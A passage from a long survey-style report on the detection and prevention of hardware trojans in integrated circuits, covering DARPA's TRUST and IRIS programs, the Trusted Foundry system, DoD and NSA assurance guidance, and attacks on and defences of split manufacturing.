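which amounts to treating every detection rate as equally likely before the test. For *p* = 0.9, the confidence first reaches 90% when *n* is 21. A test of the 90% target therefore needs at least 21 changed transistors, even if the contractor finds every one. Contractors who miss some need a larger test: out of 1,000 changed transistors, they would have to find 913.

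By the same formula, the blue team's score of ten out of ten on three of the chips in the 2023 trial supports a detection rate of only 81% at this confidence level.

False alarms need a similar margin. To show with 90% confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in 1,000, a contractor examining 100,000 transistors can raise at most 87 false alarms. A contractor who raises none still needs at least 2,302 separate verdicts. Methods that assess a chip as a whole, such as comparing its power use with a fingerprint, produce only one verdict per chip, so the contractor would have to test about 2,300 clean chips without a mistake. Wilt and colleagues therefore concluded that such methods would need many test chips.

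### Two altered transistors in a million

Collins (2007), in *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, illustrated the scoring with a million-transistor chip in which an attacker had altered two transistors. Both were in a 2,048-transistor adder, a circuit that adds numbers. In Tatum's account, one alteration is always on, the other responds to a particular input, and the adder gets one bit wrong in one possible sum.

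Collins compared two ways of testing the chip. A test of individual transistors finds one of the two altered ones and wrongly flags four others, for a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of four in a million. A functional test shows that the adder gives a wrong answer and flags the whole circuit, including both altered transistors and 2,046 good ones, for a false-alarm rate of about two in 1,000. Neither test would meet the first-phase targets.

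Yet either one would give a buyer reason to reject the chip. Tatum explains that the exact location also matters because it shows investigators how the attacker works and where in the supply chain the change was probably made. The example also makes functional testing look more effective than it is, because a tester who tried random sums would almost certainly never reach the affected one.

If missing one altered transistor doesn't make missing the next more likely, a method with a 90% detection rate would find at least one altered transistor in a two-transistor trojan 99% of the time, and in a three-transistor trojan 99.9% of the time. Collins listed whether this holds as an unsolved problem. An attacker could well use the same kind of change throughout. For example, an inspector who couldn't see one of the look-alike swaps in the 28 nm Ibex processor would miss the other as well.

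Counting transistors can also hide a weakness against small trojans. Suppose the red team plants one trojan of 1,000 transistors and 20 trojans of two transistors each. A contractor who finds only the large one has found 1,000 of the 1,040 changed transistors, or 96%, and passes the first phase despite missing 20 of the 21 trojans. The scorers could avoid this by grading small trojans separately, but they would need many of them, because finding both transistors of a single two-transistor trojan supports a detection rate of only 46% at the required confidence.

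### Why a clean record doesn't establish trust

Wilt and colleagues argue that a buyer can't establish trust from a supplier's past good performance. Someone with access to a design may choose not to tamper with it if the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit. A foundry that has delivered 100 clean designs may be honest, or it may be waiting for one that is worth attacking. The buyer therefore has to check every design separately, relying only on data that trusted parties have measured.

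The argument depends on what sort of attacker the buyer fears. Collins assumed a patient nation with a modern chip industry and ample time, and a clean record is weak evidence that such an attacker hasn't tampered with the chips. It is stronger evidence when the concern is a supplier that tampers often or carelessly. The scorers didn't estimate how likely an attack was. They assumed the attacker had access and asked only whether a trusted party could detect a change.

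A similar doubt applies to TRUST's own detection rates, which measure past performance against changes that a red team chose. An attacker who learns how a detection method works can choose different changes to evade it. DeTrust, for example, got past FANCI this way.

### TRUST's missing scores

Raytheon received $10.7 million for the second phase in December 2008 and another $10.7 million for the third in February 2010, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*. The targets were conditions for moving to the next phase, so the early results were presumably good enough for DARPA to continue. However, the contract announcements don't include scores, and the third phase's results can't be inferred from a later contract because there was no fourth phase.

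DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) puts TRUST spending in fiscal year 2010 at $35.3 million and describes a product that "transitioned to the DoD". It also lists work to protect FPGAs from unauthorised substitution, and an integrated toolset for ASICs and FPGAs that was ready to hand over. It says contractors had "quantified performance" of destructive and non-destructive methods on 45 nm chips, but gives none of the figures. DARPA doesn't appear to have published the detection rates, false-alarm rates or examination times that contractors achieved in any phase.

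Some results may have circulated among a restricted audience. GOMACTech (2011), a conference on microelectronics for government systems, held a session on trust in chips a month after Raytheon's third phase was due to end. It admitted only US citizens and permanent residents, who had to sign a non-disclosure statement. Detailed scores would help an attacker decide which changes to make, which is a reasonable argument for withholding them. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone found 99% of the changes in a chip of 50 million transistors, or did so in 120 hours.

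Tatum's thesis describes a limited outside test of one part of the approach. Tatum used commercial design software to imitate the step that compares two netlists, and connected a pair of inverters with wires of different lengths and widths. Such differences can slow a signal, but a netlist records only which components are connected. Tatum concluded that the TRUST tools didn't effectively check for faults of this kind. A foundry could use that gap to slow a circuit without adding or removing a gate. However, an inspector might still notice a longer wire by comparing the shapes in the layout file with an image of the silicon.

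### IRIS and chips that come with only a datasheet

A buyer of a ready-made chip usually has no design to compare it with, only a datasheet describing its intended function. IRIS, short for Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits, addressed this case. DARPA's *IRIS Test Article Generation* (2011) states that the program should work out a chip's function and "determine unambiguously" whether anyone had maliciously modified it, preferably without destroying the chip.

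An instrument first images the chip, then software identifies the transistors and determines how they are connected. DARPA's *IRIS* describes determining the connections as NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case without the computing time growing explosively as the circuit gets larger. Someone then has to work out what the circuit does.

Luna was developing software for that final step in 2012. The software divides a netlist into its major functions and then into smaller ones, while combining gates into simple functions and those into larger ones, until the top-down and bottom-up descriptions meet. It also helps turn datasheet statements into propositions that it can test against the netlist.

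Even if all of this worked perfectly, an analyst would still have to judge whether a function missing from the datasheet was a trojan or, for example, a factory test interface like the one in the ProASIC3, so "unambiguously" was a very ambitious goal.

The other half of IRIS concerned how long chips last. An attacker can sabotage a chip by making it wear out early, without adding any logic. Chips age in several known ways. For example, electric current gradually moves metal atoms along the wires, and the thin insulation inside transistors breaks down. A tester can run chips under stress and count how many survive, but by the same formula as before, 21 chips would all have to survive to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence, and 229 to show 99% reliability. The US military buys only about 1% of the world's chips and may have few of a particular type to spare. DARPA therefore wanted contractors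 to model the ageing and estimate a chip's lifespan from fewer samples.

The institute that made the test chips for TRUST also made those for IRIS. DARPA's *IRIS Test Article Generation* (2011) lists an award of $14.9 million for chips and design files over two phases, and USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) mentions about ten designs in three years. Some had only digital circuits, while others also had analog ones, which work with continuous voltages. Under the plan in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2012), contractors would first work out the functions of unaltered 45 nm chips and move on to modified ones a year later. The lifespan tests would start with digital chips made in a 90 nm process and chips with both kinds of circuits made in a 130 nm one.

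### A microscope for finding counterfeits

The best documented product of IRIS is the Advanced Scanning Optical Microscope, which the research institute SRI International developed. It scans a chip with a very narrow infrared laser beam to show how the chip is built and what its circuits do, down to individual transistors, without damaging it. DARPA (2014) announced in September that SRI had supplied the microscope to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana, where engineers would use it for forensic work, including on chips that the police had confiscated.

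The announcement is mainly about counterfeits, which are often easier to detect. An old or inferior chip sold under a false label may contain a completely different circuit, and an investigator can often buy a genuine chip for comparison. Finding two altered transistors in an otherwise correct chip is much harder. The transfer is good evidence that the Navy considered the microscope useful, but DARPA published no detection rate for it.

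In December, DARPA (2014) also reported that researchers from the Navy laboratory, the Air Force and the University of Southern California had found the design fault that was making a chip behave erratically. They corrected it by altering the circuitry with a 1,340 nm infrared laser. Engineers normally make such repairs with an ion beam, which can destroy the chip and any evidence it holds for an investigation. However, the researchers already knew that something was wrong with this chip, whereas a well-made trojan causes no symptoms until it is triggered.

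DARPA budgeted about $83 million for IRIS from 2010 to 2013, and the program continued into a third phase. One university grant from that phase ran until May 2018, according to the Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III*. DARPA now lists the program as complete. It doesn't appear to have published numerical targets for IRIS like those it set for TRUST. It also doesn't appear to have published whether contractors found the changes in the modified 45 nm chips, or how few samples they needed to predict a chip's lifespan.

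## The Trusted Foundry program and the turn to evidence

DARPA paid contractors to find trojans in finished chips. The Pentagon's purchasing rules came from a more pessimistic view, that testing could never be enough and the military had to control who made its chips. A Defense Science Board task force set out this view in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), two years before TRUST began. "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication," it wrote, and it warned buyers not to rely on electrical testing or reverse engineering to find unwanted alterations. The task force also worried that foreign foundries might leak classified designs, shorten a chip's life by slightly changing the spacing of its wires, or stop deliveries during a war.

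Later research supports the task force's doubts about electrical testing, which A2 and Becker's random number generator both evaded. Reverse engineering did better in the 2023 blind trial than the task force expected, but it required a trustworthy layout file and destroyed the chips.

### The IBM contract and the accreditation rule

For about ten years, the military had obtained most of its classified chips from government-owned or dedicated factories. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran one, but it had become obsolete and was too expensive to keep up to date. Sandia National Laboratories ran another, which couldn't supply the necessary variety and volume. In October 2003 Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy for trusted chips. The next year the Pentagon started the Trusted Foundry program by signing a contract with IBM, one of the last companies with a leading-edge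 factory in the United States. Under this "take-or-pay" contract, the government paid for an agreed amount of production whether or not it ordered that many chips. The task force called the program a good start but only a temporary measure.

The Pentagon later extended the idea to other companies. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits suppliers that design, make, test or distribute chips. According to the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), accreditation depends on "the integrity of the associated people and processes". DMEA therefore vouches for the supplier and doesn't examine each chip. DoD Instruction 5200.44 requires military programs to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers.

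The Trusted Foundry program gives less protection against trojans than its name suggests. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) presents the findings of a panel that Victoria Coleman chaired as the Air Force's chief scientist. The panel found that the program mainly keeps classified information away from unauthorised people. For example, staff with security clearances might watch over the masks and wafers, and a company might package the chips in a secured room. The program relies on ordinary commercial practice to keep the chips free of alterations, but doesn't verify that they are. The panel considered it reasonable to assume that cleared staff haven't tampered with a chip, but impossible to prove.

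Secrecy helps somewhat, because an attacker who can't study a design will have trouble finding a useful place for a trojan. But it doesn't stop a cleared employee who has the layout file.

The accreditation rule also covers only a small part of what the military buys. Most chips in its equipment are ready-made commercial products, and programs order custom chips only as a last resort. The 2005 task force thought ready-made chips carried less risk if the seller didn't know they were going into weapons, though it warned that this might not protect them fully. The ProASIC3 shows one limit of buying anonymously, because its hidden function was in every copy.

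### A customer with 1% of the market

The task force estimated that the Pentagon bought 1% to 2% of the world's chips and needed at least 50 to 60 new types of critical chip a year. If the government built a $30 billion factory, spread the cost over five years and made 60 new designs a year, each design would have to bear $100 million before staff and materials. The number of designs has probably risen since 2005, but TSMC spreads its costs over thousands of products. Another Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2017 that a government-owned foundry was unaffordable.

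IBM had already given up its own factories by then. In 2014 it agreed to transfer its chip-making business to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi government fund, and paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it. Coleman's review dates the Trusted Foundry program from this deal, although the Defense Science Board had described the program in 2005. The military's main trusted supplier now had a foreign owner. In 2018 GlobalFoundries also stopped competing at the leading edge when it halted work on its 7 nm process, which left 12 nm as its most advanced.

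DMEA accredited the 12 nm process on 31 March 2023, when TSMC was already making 3 nm chips. According to Coleman, the Pentagon had no plan to accredit anything more advanced. It had little power to persuade a leading foundry to accept its rules because military demand had shrunk to a small share of the market, as *Warfighter Advantage* (2025) notes.

### A GPS chip that no trusted supplier could make

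A program to develop a new military GPS receiver needed a custom chip that no accredited supplier could make. Senior officials refused its request for an exemption from the accreditation rule. The program then listed the threats to the chip and the protections it could apply, circulated the analysis to DARPA, Sandia and others, and won approval to use a commercial foundry. The program took more than two years to gain access to the technology.

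One protection was to leave the military features out of the chip until after manufacture. The foundry would make what looked like a civilian part, so it would have no military secrets to steal and less idea of what to attack.

The program also required the companies designing the chip to hand over all their design information so that government engineers could check it. Because of licences and non-disclosure agreements, the files lacked some critical blocks from outside sellers, and the engineers couldn't fully rebuild and verify the design. They couldn't have checked the missing blocks for a trojan, even if the foundry was honest.

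### Trusting people or trusting data

The GPS program led to an approach called microelectronics quantifiable assurance. Modern foundries already record what happens to each batch of wafers, because small variations can ruin the chips. Under this approach, the foundry gives some of those records to the government, whose analysts look for signs of tampering. For instance, if a batch waited much longer than usual between two steps, someone may have had time to interfere with it. Analysts may also find that the foundry treated a military batch differently from others or made more chips than the customer ordered. The approach also covers design, where engineers can lay out the circuit in ways that prevent or expose an added trojan.

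In 2022 a congressional committee said that this approach looked more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries. The Pentagon had argued that it couldn't plan a transition until someone had proved the new method at least as protective as the old one. The committee feared that this condition was impossible to meet because any security model is so hard to prove, and it ordered the Air Force's chief scientist to review the matter.

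Coleman's panel had 27 members from government, defence companies, the chip industry and universities. It said that the Trusted Foundry program relies on trusted people, while quantifiable assurance relies on data, and it thought the military needed both. An old factory with little automation produces few useful records, so inspectors there have to depend on people. In a highly automated factory, extra human controls cost a lot and add little. Data checks also can't satisfy the laws that restrict who may see classified or export-controlled designs. The panel therefore proposed optional controls that a program could add to a foundry's normal process, depending on whether it was buying parts for, say, nuclear weapons or office equipment.

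The main trial of quantifiable assurance, led by Microsoft, involved three chips designed by the defence companies BAE and Raytheon. Intel made two of them and GlobalFoundries made the third. The companies already collected all the data the government wanted except the country of origin, but they supplied it in different formats. Some design-software vendors also required a non-disclosure agreement before anyone could see their tools' output. Reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. They were still assessing the manufacturing data when the panel reported.

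This shows that foundries can supply the records. Coleman's review gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from it how often analysts would find a trojan in them. The trial also treated all threats as equally likely and equally harmful, which would be a poor basis for deciding what to check first.

### Whether the foundry is the main threat

The panel rated each stage of a custom chip's life for the risk that someone would alter the chip and the risk that someone would see information they shouldn't. It assumed that an alteration at any stage would have serious consequences, so its ratings for the risk of alteration differ because of how likely an alteration is at each stage.

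| Stage | Likelihood of alteration | Risk from alteration | Risk to confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High | Depends on the program |
| Verification of the design | Medium | Medium to high | Depends on the program |
| Making the masks | Low | Medium to low | Low |
| Making the wafers | Low | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | High | Medium to high |
| Testing the finished chip | High | High | Medium to high |
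| Configuration and programming | High | High | Depends on the program |

The panel thought masks and wafers were the least vulnerable part of chipmaking at state-of-the-art factories, and that either would be extremely difficult to alter undetected. It complained that past efforts had concentrated on protecting these stages and neglected more vulnerable ones, and it recommended that the Pentagon not prioritize masks and wafers for new spending. The Pentagon also has more influence over design than over manufacturing, since its own contractors do much of the design work.

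Many academic researchers assume the opposite. Becker, Yang, Dorschel and their colleagues studied attackers at or near the foundry, and some designers would split production between two factories so that the untrusted one never receives the whole design. If the panel is right, such measures mostly protect the wrong stage.

The two sides disagree partly because they looked at different factories. The panel limited its review to digital custom chips made with processes of roughly 12 nm or newer. Dorschel and colleagues worked with 28 nm and 65 nm layouts, and the panel's conclusion doesn't extend to the older plants that make many military chips. The researchers also asked whether an attack is possible, while the panel asked how likely it is compared with an attack elsewhere, so both could be right.

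They do conflict over whether the factory would notice. Process records can show that a machine ran too long or that a batch went missing for an hour. But if someone alters the layout file before the foundry makes the masks, the factory will reproduce the alteration on every wafer by following its normal procedure. The look-alike cell swaps in the Ibex processor would add no steps or delays, so these records alone would be unlikely to reveal them. An engineer would have to compare the mask data with the designer's copy of the layout.

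The panel's slides don't explain in detail why it considered undetected tampering so difficult. It received classified briefings from NSA and Sandia, which may have contained good reasons. It also heard from the chip industry, and several members worked for companies that design or make advanced chips. Those companies would benefit if the military bought more from commercial suppliers. The panel may still be right, but outsiders can't check its ratings as they can check a published attack.

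### Why the panel rejected the word "quantifiable"

The panel supported quantifiable assurance but called the name a misnomer. It concluded that people can evaluate assurance from evidence and analysis but cannot measure it. This seems to contradict the aim of TRUST, whose managers hoped to give buyers a number for how far they could trust a chip.

TRUST's scorers measured how often a method finds planted changes. A buyer wants to know how likely it is that a chip contains a trojan after the method has found nothing. If *p* is the probability of a trojan before the inspection and *d* is the detection rate, and the method raises no false alarms, the probability afterwards is

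*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *d* is 99%, TRUST's most ambitious target. If one chip design in 100 contains a trojan, a clean result lowers the probability of a trojan to about one in 10,000. If one design in a million does, a clean result lowers it to about one in 100 million. The risk falls by a factor of roughly 100 in both cases, but the buyer doesn't know the initial risk.

So measurement still helps a buyer choose between inspection methods, even if it can't supply the final number. Quantifiable assurance also uses the foundry's own records, whereas TRUST's scorers accepted only data from trusted parties. A lone employee might struggle to alter a wafer and every record of it, but a foundry whose management took part in the attack could falsify or withhold the records. The panel suggested that government laboratories also examine the most sensitive chips once they are finished,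 which would bring back independent measurement and all its costs.

### From a number to a justified claim

The Pentagon adopted much of the panel's thinking, but not the word "quantifiable", in DoD Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, which took effect on 27 June 2025. The instruction defines "evidence-based assurance" as "justified confidence" based on a logical, risk-informed evaluation of evidence supported by data. The evidence can include the chip's security features, test results, precautions against counterfeits and the program's plan for managing blocks from outside sellers. It can also include the use of an accredited supplier, so accreditation is now one piece of evidence among several.

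Military departments can use accredited suppliers, rely on evidence-based assurance or adopt another risk-based method that the head of the department approves. Under the instruction, they must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available". A future GPS program could therefore use one of the other two methods if no accredited supplier could make its chip, but it couldn't ignore an accredited supplier that could.

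The Department of Defense sets no detection rate or other numerical threshold for the evidence. This is consistent with the panel's view that assurance can't be measured, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the officials who accept the evidence, and two of them could reach different conclusions about the same chip. The instruction defines trusted microelectronics as chips that work as intended and are free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental. No available test can establish this. Doing so would mean solving DARPA's "if and only if" problem, so in practice officials have to accept evidence that falls short of the definition.

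The same approach is gaining support outside the military. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) describes a growing consensus on evidence-based security throughout a chip's life, with different levels of assurance for different uses.

### NSA's three levels of assurance

NSA had already defined such levels for custom military chips, including FPGAs. In its *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), the level depends first on how much harm would result if the whole system, such as an aircraft, failed or came under enemy control.

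| Level | Harm from failure or subversion | Effect on essential military capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A meaningful loss of government capability, or harm to US personnel, property or interests | They remain available |
| 2 | Grave consequences or serious harm | They may degrade, but backups exist and the failure doesn't spread across many systems |
| 3 | Extremely grave consequences, possibly a threat to the government's existence | They stop, and the failure may quickly spread to many other systems |

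The program then considers each chip. In a level 3 aircraft, a chip stays at level 3 if its failure would end the mission or degrade it unacceptably. The chip drops to level 2 if the degradation would be tolerable and to level 1 if it would be negligible. But an attacker may be able to use a minor chip to reach a more important one, so engineers must also look at what each chip connects to. NSA gives the example of a simple power distribution component whose subversion could be catastrophic. No chip on a network may have a lower level than another chip that trusts it or has an unfiltered connection to it.

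The level determines which attacks the program must guard against. NSA rates attacks by the access, technology and investment they require and by their usefulness to the attacker. The investment can range from minimal resources to a national effort. Usefulness depends on what the attack achieves and how well the attacker can aim it. At level 3, programs must also consider "blind" attacks, whose targets and results the attacker can barely control. Because these risks vary widely between systems, NSA recommends a full risk analysis of each one.

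Under NSA's level 1 guide for FPGAs, *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), an adversary altering a whole family of FPGAs at the design stage doesn't count as a threat, although NSA still asks programs to report which devices they use. The level 3 guide, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), does count this as a threat, along with an adversary altering the vendor's design software while the vendor is developing it. If a spy had designed the hidden function in the ProASIC3, a level 1 program could have followed the guide and still bought the chip.

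A level describes how much protection a chip needs. It isn't an estimate of the chance that the chip contains a trojan, and nobody has shown how much less likely a trojan is when a team follows the level 3 guide rather than the level 1 guide.

### The 2026 catalogue of threats to custom chips

NSA published the first of its guides for ASICs on 25 August 2026, along with a catalogue of threats. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalogue sorts the ways an adversary could compromise a chip into 18 categories. These categories include tampering with the design requirements, the computer systems that hold the files, the design software and the blocks from outside sellers.

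Rambus, which sells chip security technology, gives a fuller account of the guide. The guide describes threats to the requirements, code, netlist, layout, wafers, testing, packaging, delivery and user documentation. It repeats that programs must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. If other suppliers handle any stage, it also advises programs to run extra checks on that stage. This resembles the panel's combination of trusted people and independent evidence, though the guide applies it to far more than the factory. The guide mainly covers single-chip packages and excludes the software that runs on them.

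It also covers only level 1. NSA plans two more reports for ASICs, so four years after defining the levels, it has still not published a guide specifically for the custom chips whose failure would do the most harm. FPGAs have had guides for all three levels since June 2023.

Ready-made chips, the kind the military buys most, have no guide at any level. NSA listed three guides for them among its available or expected publications in 2022, but its public list of reports, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, includes none of them. According to the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019), companies that buy chips from others rarely have the equipment to detect a malicious circuit, and their staff often lack the training for the more complicated inspections.

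## Split manufacturing and crowded layouts

A designer who has to use an untrusted foundry can withhold part of the chip from it. Someone at the foundry would then see the transistors but not how most of them connect, and would have trouble finding a useful place for a trojan. The designer can also pack the layout so tightly that extra gates don't fit. Both methods are meant to prevent trojans, so they don't depend on the buyer finding one later.

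### Two foundries for one chip

A chip's wires lie in several layers of metal, numbered M1, M2 and so on from the bottom. The wires get thicker and farther apart towards the top. In one 45 nm process, the distance from one wire to the next grows from 130 nm in M1 to 1,600 nm in the top layer. An old factory can therefore make a chip's upper wires even if it cannot make the transistors.

In split manufacturing, the designer completes the layout and then cuts the file at one of the metal layers. The untrusted foundry receives only the lower part, from which it makes the transistors and the lowest wires. It then ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted factory, which lines up its own masks with the wafers and adds the remaining wires.

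The two factories' processes have to fit together. Each via that the trusted factory adds must land on a wire that the other foundry made, so

wire width ≥ via width + 2 × margin

where the margin is the extra metal that the trusted factory's rules require on each side of the via. An older factory makes larger vias, so the designer may have to widen the wires and give up some of the density that the advanced foundry offers.

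*The Cat and Mouse in Split Manufacturing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains why the choice of layer is a compromise. A cut just above M1 hides nearly all the connections, but the trusted factory must make the fine wires of M2 and M3, which requires expensive equipment. With a cut above M4, a cheaper trusted factory can make the remaining layers, but the attacker sees many more connections. A low cut can also force designers to rework ready-made memory blocks, which typically use four or five metal layers.

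### IARPA's Trusted Integrated Chips program

Chip companies first proposed splitting production in the early 2000s. They wanted to waste fewer chips by adding the upper wires only to lower layers that had no defects. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford suggested the idea to DARPA in about 2006. IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, took it up in 2011 with its Trusted Integrated Chips program.

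*Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011) presented the plan to potential contractors. A leading commercial foundry, probably abroad, would use 15 to 25 masks to make the lower layers, and a secure American factory would use one to eight more to finish the chip. The program would start at 130 nm and reach 22 nm within about four years. IARPA wanted "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuits. It also sought ways to disguise the gates in the lower layers, check the finished chips and stack chips.

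According to the slides, any malicious circuits would be "either detected or simply not powered", because power reaches the transistors through the upper wires. This seems too optimistic, because standard cells usually draw power from metal strips that run along each row near the bottom of the chip. An extra cell in a row would draw power from the same strips as its neighbours.

Six organisations had designed chips for the program by October 2013, according to Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013). GlobalFoundries made the lower layers, and IBM's factory in Burlington, Vermont, added the wires. Each team then put its own technology on top, such as Stanford's new kind of memory and Raytheon's image sensor. The program was moving to 65 nm and planned to reach 28 nm in 2014.

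Carnegie Mellon was one of the six. *Building trusted ICs using split fabrication* (Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues, 2014) reports on the university's 130 nm test chips, whose fabrication was split between two factories just above M1. The split barely reduced speed or increased area. Another group made a split FPGA with 1.3 million transistors. So the method works, at least on small chips in older processes.

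The program also showed that such an arrangement can be fragile. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's factories in 2015, so the same parent company then owned both the Burlington plant and the foundry that had made the lower layers.

### How many gates a gate could be

IARPA's "near 100% assurance" doesn't specify what an attacker must be unable to do. *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) proposed a precise definition called *k*-security. The definition assumes the attacker already has the chip's complete netlist and wants to alter one particular gate. The layout contains that gate, but many wires are missing, so the attacker has to work out which one it is.

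A gate in the layout is *k*-secure if it could be any of at least *k* gates in the netlist. A netlist gate counts as a possibility only if, with that match fixed, every gate in the layout can be paired with a netlist gate of the same type so that every visible wire also appears in the netlist. The chip is *k*-secure if every gate is.

For example, a circuit might have four gates in a row, AND → OR → AND → OR, the last of which unlocks a door. The designer can move any of the three wires between the gates to the trusted upper layers.

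| Wires moved up | What the foundry sees | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| None | AND → OR → AND → OR | 1 |
| The first | A lone AND, and OR → AND → OR | 1 |
| The second | Two separate pairs, each AND → OR | 2 |
| All three | Two ANDs and two ORs | 2 |

Hiding the first wire adds no security, because only one arrangement fits what remains. Hiding the second leaves two identical pairs, and the attacker can't tell which controls the door. Hiding the other two wires as well adds no more security, because the circuit has only two gates of each type. For the same reason, a chip with a single gate of some rare type can't be more than 1-secure.

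An attacker who picks one of *k* candidates at random has a 1 in *k* chance of being right. They could also alter all *k* candidates, so *k* must be large enough to make that impractical. Calculating *k* for a large circuit is difficult because no known method for matching one network to another is fast in every case.

The 1 in *k* chance also assumes that an attacker can't learn anything from the gates' positions. Layout software normally puts connected gates close together, which would reveal many of the hidden wires. A designer can prevent this by keeping the hidden connections from the software, but connected gates may then end up far apart, and the longer wires slow the chip and use more power. Wang and colleagues put the overhead at up to 200%. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues, 2017) gives about 200% for delay alone, so signals take about three times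 as long.

Perez and Pagliarini object that an attacker with the netlist must have help inside the design company, and that the same insider could steal the full layout, including the upper wires. They conclude that split manufacturing then makes little sense. Their objection is convincing if the aim is to stop someone copying the chip, since a thief with the netlist could make a new layout. It is less convincing for trojans, because the source code of some processors is public. An attacker could use it to reconstruct much of the netlist without an insider, but would still have to find the right gate in the layout.

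### Guessing the missing wires

Most researchers assume a weaker attacker who has only the lower layers. That attacker can still exploit the fact that layout software tends to place connected parts close together. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) describes the proximity attack, which connects each loose end to the nearest plausible partner. The attacker rules out connections between two inputs and those that would send a signal round in a loop. Each loose end in these designs also has just one partner, which reduces the possibilities for *N* missing connections from 2 to the power *N*² to *N*!. For ten connections, the number falls from about 10³⁰ to 3.6 million, and the attacker then uses distance to choose one.

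The attack recovered an average of 96% of the missing connections across nine small circuits. The designers had divided each circuit into two blocks and hidden only the wires that ran between the blocks or outside the circuit, so there were few connections to guess.

Rajendran and colleagues' defence swaps some of a block's connection points, so that the nearest partner is often the wrong one. The attacker still got 87% of the connections right, but the reconstructed circuits gave the wrong value for 42% of output bits, compared with 50% for random outputs. The researchers therefore argue that the share of correct connections is a misleading measure of a defence. I agree when the attacker wants to copy the chip and needs all of it to work. But someone planting a trojan may need to understand only a few gates, so 87% could be enough.

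Many modern designs aren't divided into blocks, and the proximity attack does much worse on them. Wang and colleagues found that it recovered only 24% of connections in such designs. Their own attack, which they first published in 2016, recovered 68%. It uses three further clues. A gate can drive only a limited load, a signal must arrive before the clock's next tick, and a wire that stops at the cut usually points towards its destination. The program then chooses all the connections together so as to minimise

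Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the distance from output *i* to input *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is the amount of load that output *i* drives at input *j*. If the solution contains a loop, the program forbids the longest guessed connection in it and starts again. According to Sengupta and colleagues, this attack showed that most earlier defences were highly vulnerable.

These averages come mainly from small circuits. Perez and Pagliarini collected results for larger ones.

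| Attack | Gates in the circuit | Missing connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity, design in blocks | 3,513 | 94% |
| Proximity, design not in blocks | 3,513 | 42% |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,513 | 93% |
| Proximity, design not in blocks | 94,249 | Under 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 94,249 | 17% |
| Search by position and wiring (2016) | 847,000 | At most about 5% |
| Machine learning (2018) | 847,000 | About 2% |

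If a trojan depends on three hidden connections and the attacker's errors are independent, a 68% success rate per connection gives a 31% chance of getting all three right, while a 17% rate gives about 0.5%. The attacker can improve those odds with a shortlist. In the 847,000-gate circuit, one version of the 2016 search listed the correct partner among its candidates 82% of the time, though it rarely identified which candidate was correct.

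Li, Patnaik and colleagues trained a neural network on the same sort of clues and on images of the layout (*Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2020). Knechtel, Yu and colleagues (2021) report that this approach recovers 12% to 21% more connections than Wang's attack. This gain is modest and wouldn't make much difference for large circuits.

Another kind of attack ignores position and treats the hidden wiring as a set of switches with unknown settings. A logic-solving program then searches for settings that make the circuit behave correctly. Perez and Pagliarini report that two such attacks from 2019 fully recovered the function of the 94,249-gate circuit. However, these attacks normally require a working chip to check the settings against. A foundry making the first batch wouldn't have one, but it might be able to buy one before making the next.

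### Misleading layouts and hidden keys

Defenders have tried to make the visible layout less informative. Wang and colleagues move selected gates away from their natural positions, which lengthens the wires by 3.2% on average and adds 0.26% to delay and 0.27% to power use. The average error rate of the reconstructed circuits rose from under 50% to over 80%. This method adds far less overhead than *k*-security, but it offers no guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof and tested it only against clues they knew about.

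*Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) goes further by giving the layout software a circuit with deliberately false connections. The software places the gates to suit those connections, and the trusted factory restores the true ones in the upper wires. An attacker who joins neighbouring gates therefore tends to reconstruct the false circuit.

*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* describes a defence that adds gates to the lower layers. Each added gate needs a secret bit to work properly, and the trusted factory supplies these bits, which form a key, through the upper wires. The attacker may know everything about the method except the key, and a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. The paper includes a formal definition of security and proofs, which most of the earlier defences lack.

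### Trojans that don't need to know the function

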